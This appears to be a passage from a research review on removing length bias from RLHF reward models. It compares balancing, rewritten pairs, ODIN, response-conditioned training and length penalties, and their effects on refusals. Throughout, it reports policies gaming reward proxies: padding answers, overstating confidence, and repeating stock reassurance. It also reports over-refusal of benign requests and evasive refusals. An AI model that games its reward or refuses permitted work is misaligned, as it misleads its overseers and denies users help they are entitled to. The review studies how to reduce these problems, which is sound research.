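Balancing can only discard pairs, and length and content still vary together in the pairs that remain. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) created pairs that differ in either length or content, but not both.

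Suppose a reward model prefers a 200-token response A to an 80-token response B. A language model then shortens A to about B's length while keeping its meaning. If the reward model now prefers B, length probably decided the original comparison. The shortened A and B become a new training pair, with B labeled as chosen. Other pairs compare A with an equally long version with worse content, such as missing details or wrong facts.

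The researchers sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer and used GPT-4o-mini to produce about 945,000 variations on them. By this test, length had decided 47% of the original comparisons. The final training set contained about 412,000 pairs.

They then trained policies with PPO and compared them with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval, where an automatic judge picks the better of two answers to each of a set of general instructions. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a policy would win if both answers were equally long.

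| Reward model used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| Retrained on the rewritten pairs | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

Answers became almost half as long and won more often by both measures, but the reward models' own scores were much less impressive. On pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, the original model was right 25% of the time and the retrained one 49%. The retrained model had stopped favoring long answers, but its accuracy was still only about chance. On RewardBench, every model in the comparison averaged between 48% and 51%, also about chance. Better judgment of content therefore can't easily explain why the policies' answers won more often.

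The labels may be part of the problem. Kim and colleagues replaced the original preference labels with a reward model's. B beats the shortened A because that model scored it higher, and nobody checked whether people would agree.

### Separate scores for length and quality

Other methods change the reward model instead of the pairs. Shen and colleagues proposed using separate "experts" within the model for the features that track length and those that track quality. ODIN, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, has become the usual point of comparison. It gives one language model two small output layers, or heads, one for quality and one for length. Developers discard the length head before training a policy.

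Nothing in the ordinary loss would make the heads specialize, so the method needs an extra term. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, use this one in a related design:

|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation over a batch of responses. Training lowers this quantity by bringing the first correlation toward zero and the second toward one. A further term keeps the two heads from relying on the same combination of internal features.

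A quality score can depend on length even when its correlation with length is zero. This can happen if the score rises until a response reaches 100 tokens and falls just as steeply afterward. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to methods that only remove linear relationships. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues) addresses it by first estimating the shape of the relationship between length and reward.

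Developers can also correct a reward model after training. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the effect of length from a batch of scored responses, without new preference data or retraining. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length as well as paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt.

Independent tests of ODIN have had mixed results. In Kim and colleagues' version, the policy's answers averaged 1,026 characters, about half the original length, but its length-controlled win rate fell from 19% to 12%. Cai and colleagues found that ODIN improved both reward models and policies, though less than their own method did. Both groups were proposing a competing method and may have tuned ODIN less carefully than their own.

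### Comparing prompts instead of responses

Cai and colleagues first tested how much reward models depend on the prompt. They trained models on conversations from the OpenAssistant project, then replaced every test prompt with the words "empty prompt". Accuracy hardly changed. One Llama model scored 57.9% with the real prompts and 58.2% without them. Across six models, at least 88% of choices stayed the same.

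The chosen response was longer in 59.8% of the test pairs, so length could account for most of this accuracy. For a fairer test, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each pair twice, once with the chosen response shorter and once with it longer. Any rule based only on length scores exactly 50% on the rewritten pairs.

When two responses both answered the question but only one kept to a stated word limit, the same models picked the right one only about half the time. They had learned to favor long responses but not to check length against what the prompt asked for.

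Cai and colleagues' method teaches this comparison by holding the response fixed and changing the prompt. Let x be the original prompt. They create x₁ by adding a length requirement that the chosen response breaks, and x₂ by adding one that the rejected response meets. The additional loss is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x₁, chosen)) − λ · log σ(r(x₂, rejected) − r(x, rejected)),

where λ sets the relative weight of the two parts. If the chosen response has 120 words, x₁ might ask for 100 words or fewer, and the response should score lower with that limit than without it. If the rejected response has 60 words, the same limit should raise its score. Each comparison involves a single response, so a general preference for long or short text can't settle it.

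Both parts are necessary. Adding any length requirement always lowers the score in the first part and always raises it in the second, so a model trained on only one part can learn that rule without counting words. Models trained on either part alone picked the response that kept to the limit 33% to 46% of the time, which is worse than chance.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the length-balanced test, across six starting models |
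|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54–61% |
| ODIN | 56–68% |
| Response-conditioned | 70–73% |

Training a policy with PPO against the strongest response-conditioned reward model, rather than the ordinary one, cut answer length by more than half and raised the win rate against the starting model from 40% to 49%. Ties may explain why the win rate was still below 50%.

The extra pairs roughly double the training data, but Cai and colleagues can build them without another language model, just by adding a sentence to existing prompts. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how much a larger model would gain.

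### Penalizing length while training the policy

If the reward model still favors length, developers can subtract something for each token during policy training. Singhal and colleagues used

new reward = reward + (1 − length/N) · s,

where N is roughly the average length of the starting model's answers and s is the recent standard deviation of the rewards. An answer of length N keeps its original reward, and one twice as long loses s.

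On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, training with this penalty failed to raise the reward. This fits the earlier finding that most of the gain on WebGPT came from length. On RLCD, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94 but won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

Milder changes did better on WebGPT. Rescaling the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation cut answers from 230 tokens to 128, and omitting overlong answers from the updates cut them to 127. The resulting policies won 49% and 48% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, so they lost little or nothing in quality. On the other two datasets, rescaling worked less well and omitting overlong answers made training fail.

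DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty. Park and colleagues instead put a cost of α per token into the objective from which DPO comes and repeated the derivation. The loss becomes

−log σ(D + α · (chosen length − rejected length)),

where D is the lead that ordinary DPO gives the chosen response, the difference between the two implicit rewards. If α is 0.01 and the chosen response is 50 tokens longer, length already accounts for 0.5 points of the lead, and training changes the policy less. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the policy has to make up an extra 0.5 points.

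On HH-RLHF, the penalty kept answers close to the length of the starting model's. With β at 0.05, the penalized policy wrote answers about as long as ordinary DPO's with β at 0.5, but its win rate was almost 20 points higher. So the penalty shortened answers with less loss in win rate than keeping the policy close to its starting point did. In a longer run, the penalized policy's win rate kept improving through two passes over the data, whereas ordinary DPO's peaked within the first tenth of a pass.

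The penalty is less dependable with other data and models. When Cai and colleagues used it with the recommended settings, it shortened the answers of two instruction-tuned models by 10% and 13%, but lengthened those of two base models by 13% and 7% relative to ordinary DPO. A value of α that works for one dataset may be too small for another whose responses differ more in quality or length.

### The cost when people preferred the longer response

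A method that ignores length loses accuracy wherever length was a useful guide. Bu and colleagues measured this on WebGPT by splitting the test pairs according to whether people chose the longer or the shorter response.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors where the longer response was chosen | Errors where the shorter response was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19% | 64% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% |
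| ODIN | 57.9% | 45% | 39% |
| Bu and colleagues' method | 63.2% | 30% | 47% |

The ordinary model did worse than chance when people had chosen the shorter response. Balancing and ODIN corrected this, but more than doubled the errors on the other pairs. Both methods made slightly more errors when people had chosen the longer response than when they had chosen the shorter one, which suggests a small bias toward shorter responses.

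Bu and colleagues call the two groups "length-neutral" and "length-sensitive" and argue that some questions need a detailed answer and others a short one. But they assigned each pair to a group only by which response people chose, so a question counts as "length-sensitive" even if a hurried worker picked the longer answer for no good reason. The extra errors are a real loss only where the longer response was better, and we can't tell from the table how often that was.

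Their own method keeps the length score and lets the prompt decide how much it counts:

score = quality(x, y) + w(x) · length score(x, y).

The weight w(x) comes from a third head that takes only the prompt as input. The weight could be large for a request to explain something in detail and close to zero for a simple factual question.

The researchers trained policies against each reward model and had GPT-4o compare them with the policy trained against the ordinary reward model. The balanced model's policy gave the shortest answers, averaging 125 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary policy and 198 for the starting model. It won only 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. ODIN's policy averaged 206 tokens and did about as well as the ordinary policy. The prompt-dependent model's policy averaged 228 tokens, won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%.

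The prompt-dependent reward model lost its advantage over the ordinary one in some settings. It was slightly less accurate with two other starting models and on Stack Exchange data, but it consistently beat balancing and ODIN.

Results differed on a large subset of HH-RLHF, where balancing and ODIN barely lowered accuracy (63.3% and 63.1%, compared with 63.4% for the ordinary model) and the prompt-dependent version raised it to 65.1%. If the subset mixes the two splits, we would expect this from their opposite patterns. Length would predict the combined labels poorly, so ignoring it would barely reduce accuracy, while adjusting its effect to the prompt could help with both kinds of pair. This explanation is a guess, because Bu and colleagues did not report the splits separately.

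### Pressure that moves to other features

A method that removes the preference for length can also change other features that vary with length. A penalty of p points per token shifts the average of a second feature by −p · c/β, where c is the feature's covariance with length in the starting model's responses. If c is negative, meaning that the feature is more common in short answers, the penalty increases the feature's average, even when the reward model gives it no credit.

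A length penalty would probably also favor confident responses, since expressing doubt takes extra words. Suppose length has a standard deviation of 30 tokens and a correlation of −0.1 with confidence. With β at 0.1, a penalty of 0.05 points per token would raise average confidence by 1.5 standard deviations, despite the weak correlation.

Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a penalty of 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. When they trained the model without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so training alone did not cause the changes.

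These penalties are strong. At 8 points per 100 tokens, an answer 25 tokens longer than one with an otherwise equal score loses 2 points, and would then lose the comparison 88% of the time. A milder penalty might do less damage. Accuracy could also have fallen because very short answers leave no room to work through a problem before answering, which is a simpler explanation than misplaced confidence.

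Lamparth and colleagues call the general problem *reward bias substitution*. They classify the outcome of a correction by measuring whether the trained policy's true quality rose and whether any other unwanted feature changed. When no other unwanted feature changes, a rise in quality means the correction succeeded, and a fall means the developers overcorrected. If another unwanted feature changes and quality does not improve, one bias has replaced another.

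They then prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can tell these outcomes apart, even if the testers know the true quality of every response in the set. A common way to correct a reward model is to estimate its reliance on length from such a set and subtract that amount. The reliance measured on that set is then zero by construction. But the policy then writes responses unlike those in the set, and the corrected scores may favor something else among them.

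Despite the proof, measuring several features in the trained policy's own answers is enough to distinguish the outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) along with correctness. They reviewed 30 published methods, and none had enough reported results to show that it removed one bias without causing another.

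In the experiments described above, Kim, Bu, Cai and their co-authors all trained policies, which is more informative than testing a reward model alone. But their main results cover length and win rates, so a rise in confidence could have gone unnoticed here too, especially if the judges liked confident answers.

### Length penalties and short refusals

A length penalty could also make evasive refusals more common. In the drug example from *ALERT*, the evasive reply is about 100 tokens shorter than the recommended refusal. A penalty of 0.006 points per token, about enough to cancel the preference for length in the WebGPT experiment, would give the evasive reply an advantage of 0.6 points. With β at 0.1, this would multiply its odds relative to the recommended refusal by e⁶, or about 400.

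The same length penalty can also weaken the preference for answering safe requests. In *SEAL*'s estimates, a harmless and helpful answer scored 0.47 points above a refusal. If the answer has 80 tokens and the refusal 10, the penalty cuts that lead by 0.42 points, to 0.05. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from different reward models, but it shows that a modest penalty is large enough to matter.

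The length penalty offsets the preference for longer responses in helpful pairs, but adds to the existing preference for shorter responses in harmless pairs. The length-regularized DPO loss has the same effect. With α at 0.01 and a chosen response 11 tokens shorter than the rejected one, the policy has to favor the shorter response by an extra 0.11 points.

Balancing each split of HH-RLHF separately would avoid this problem, as would a weight on length that depends on the prompt. Balancing the whole dataset at once would remove few pairs, because the length patterns in the two splits nearly cancel, and it could leave both splits as lopsided as before. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of request could still learn to favor long answers to one and short answers to the other.

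Removing an excessive preference for length may still make a reward model better at recognizing good refusals. The original reward model in Kim and colleagues' study, trained on HH-RLHF, scored 72% on ordinary chat in RewardBench but only 33% on safety. A preference for long answers could produce this gap, because complying with a dangerous request usually takes more words than declining. After full retraining on the rewritten pairs, the safety score rose to 53%, which is still close to chance.

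A test on small reasoning models suggests that a length penalty changes the style of refusals more than their number. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on math problems with the reward

accuracy × (1 − α · σ(z)),

where accuracy is 1 or 0 and z measures how long an answer is compared with other correct answers to the same problem. Afterward, on requests involving fraud and deception, the model gave terse refusals more often and softer, more nuanced ones less often. The total refusal rate changed only slightly, and the direction depended on the model.

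The training data consisted of math problems, so the penalty did not apply directly to long refusals. The shorter style apparently carried over to a different kind of request. A penalty that also applied to conversations about harmful topics could have a stronger effect.

Because this reward multiplies the whole expression by accuracy, a wrong answer scores zero however short it is, and brevity helps only among correct answers. Developers could apply the same safeguard to refusals by rewarding brevity only in responses that meet a standard of quality. They would need a reliable way to judge whether a refusal is adequate, which is much harder than checking a math answer.

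### Asking for less evasive responses

Anthropic's first remedy for evasion was the newer instruction to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. On its own, this instruction would have changed few of the original labels, because the model rarely wrote explanations that workers could reward. If both responses in every pair had independently followed the distribution in Chehbouni and colleagues' audit, only about 10% of pairs (2 × 0.118 × 0.445) would have offered a choice between an acceptable response and a failure to answer.

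*Constitutional AI* therefore changed the responses as well. A model answered a red-teaming prompt, criticized its answer using a written principle, and revised it, as in the wifi example. Anthropic trained the model on the revisions, so it could already object and explain why when the next stage began.

In that stage, a language model replaced human raters for the harmlessness comparisons. It was given two responses and a principle, such as a request to pick the less harmful one, and its probabilities for the two options became the label. Anthropic combined these labels with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and used it to train the policy. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections.

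This training also produced a new stock response. Policies that Anthropic trained for too long began telling people, in most replies to red-teaming prompts, that they were valid, valued and cared for. Others became preachy or accusatory. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage this, and used probabilities as labels to make the reward model less extreme. In one version they kept every probability between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.4 points, which limits how much the policy can gain from any one habit.

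Better labels can also help without a new way of generating responses. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision* (2026) reports that training on relabeled safety pairs lowered the refusal rate on benign requests by 2.99 percentage points relative to a control. The gain is modest, but developers can revise labels without collecting new conversations.

### Training on reasons and safe answers

*Refuse without Refusal* separates a typical refusal into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Models trained on the rationales alone refused fewer safe requests than models trained on complete refusals.

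This fits the account of refusal triggers. The stock statement is the same for every harmful request, so a model can learn to produce it whenever a familiar phrase appears. But a rationale has to mention the particular harm. If someone asks how to kill a Python process, there is no victim to describe, and the model has less of a pattern to repeat. The method would also remove the opening words that a refusal-phrase rule detects, so researchers would have to judge refusals by their content.

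OpenAI went further in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes part of the training for GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then comply fully or refuse. The newer method judges the response. In simplified form, its reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A response can earn helpfulness by doing what the person asked, or by explaining the problem and offering a safe alternative.

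Suppose someone asks about a chemical reaction that has both ordinary and dangerous uses. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The bare refusal still scores higher than the dangerous answer, but it is no longer the easiest way to get a high score.

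OpenAI found that this training made responses substantially more helpful and also safer, particularly for requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The remaining unsafe responses were less severe. The method rewards partial compliance, which users in *Let Them Down Easy!* preferred to a refusal, although many reward models scored it lower.

Rewarding safe responses for helpfulness discourages evasion, but it also makes the helpfulness score more important. If the model assigning that score favors long answers, a safe response can score higher by adding text, and the remedy for evasion would bring back verbosity. Developers would need to check the length of safe answers as well as how often the trained model refuses.

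### What each method needs to know in advance

Almost every method requires developers to identify the shortcut before they can remove it. The methods differ in what else they need.

| Method | What developers need | Main test data |
|---|---|---|
| Length balancing | A measure of length and enough pairs to discard some | WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD |
| Rewritten pairs | A model that can change length without changing content | A mixture of seven preference datasets |
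| Separate heads with a prompt-dependent weight | A measure of length | WebGPT, with a check on part of HH-RLHF |
| Response-conditioned training | A feature that a prompt can ask for and a program can check | OpenAssistant |
| Length-regularized DPO | A measure of length and a suitable penalty | HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries |
| AI feedback | Written principles that describe good and bad refusals | Red-teaming and helpfulness prompts |
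| Safe completions | A safety policy and reliable scores for safety and helpfulness | OpenAI's own prompts |

The main results for the length methods don't report the helpful and harmless splits of HH-RLHF separately. Park and colleagues trained on both together, so their win rates could hide a gain on ordinary questions and a loss on harmful ones. Researchers could check this using only the existing models and prompts, by reporting answer length, the share of bare refusals and the share of explained refusals for each split, before and after the correction.

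Adding mismatched pairs partly avoids the need to identify a shortcut, because it penalizes anything that makes an irrelevant answer look good. But it would not catch a feature that misleads people about relevant answers, such as the broken web addresses that Anthropic's workers rewarded. Balancing length would have left those addresses in place, and a length penalty might have made them more attractive because they take up so few words.
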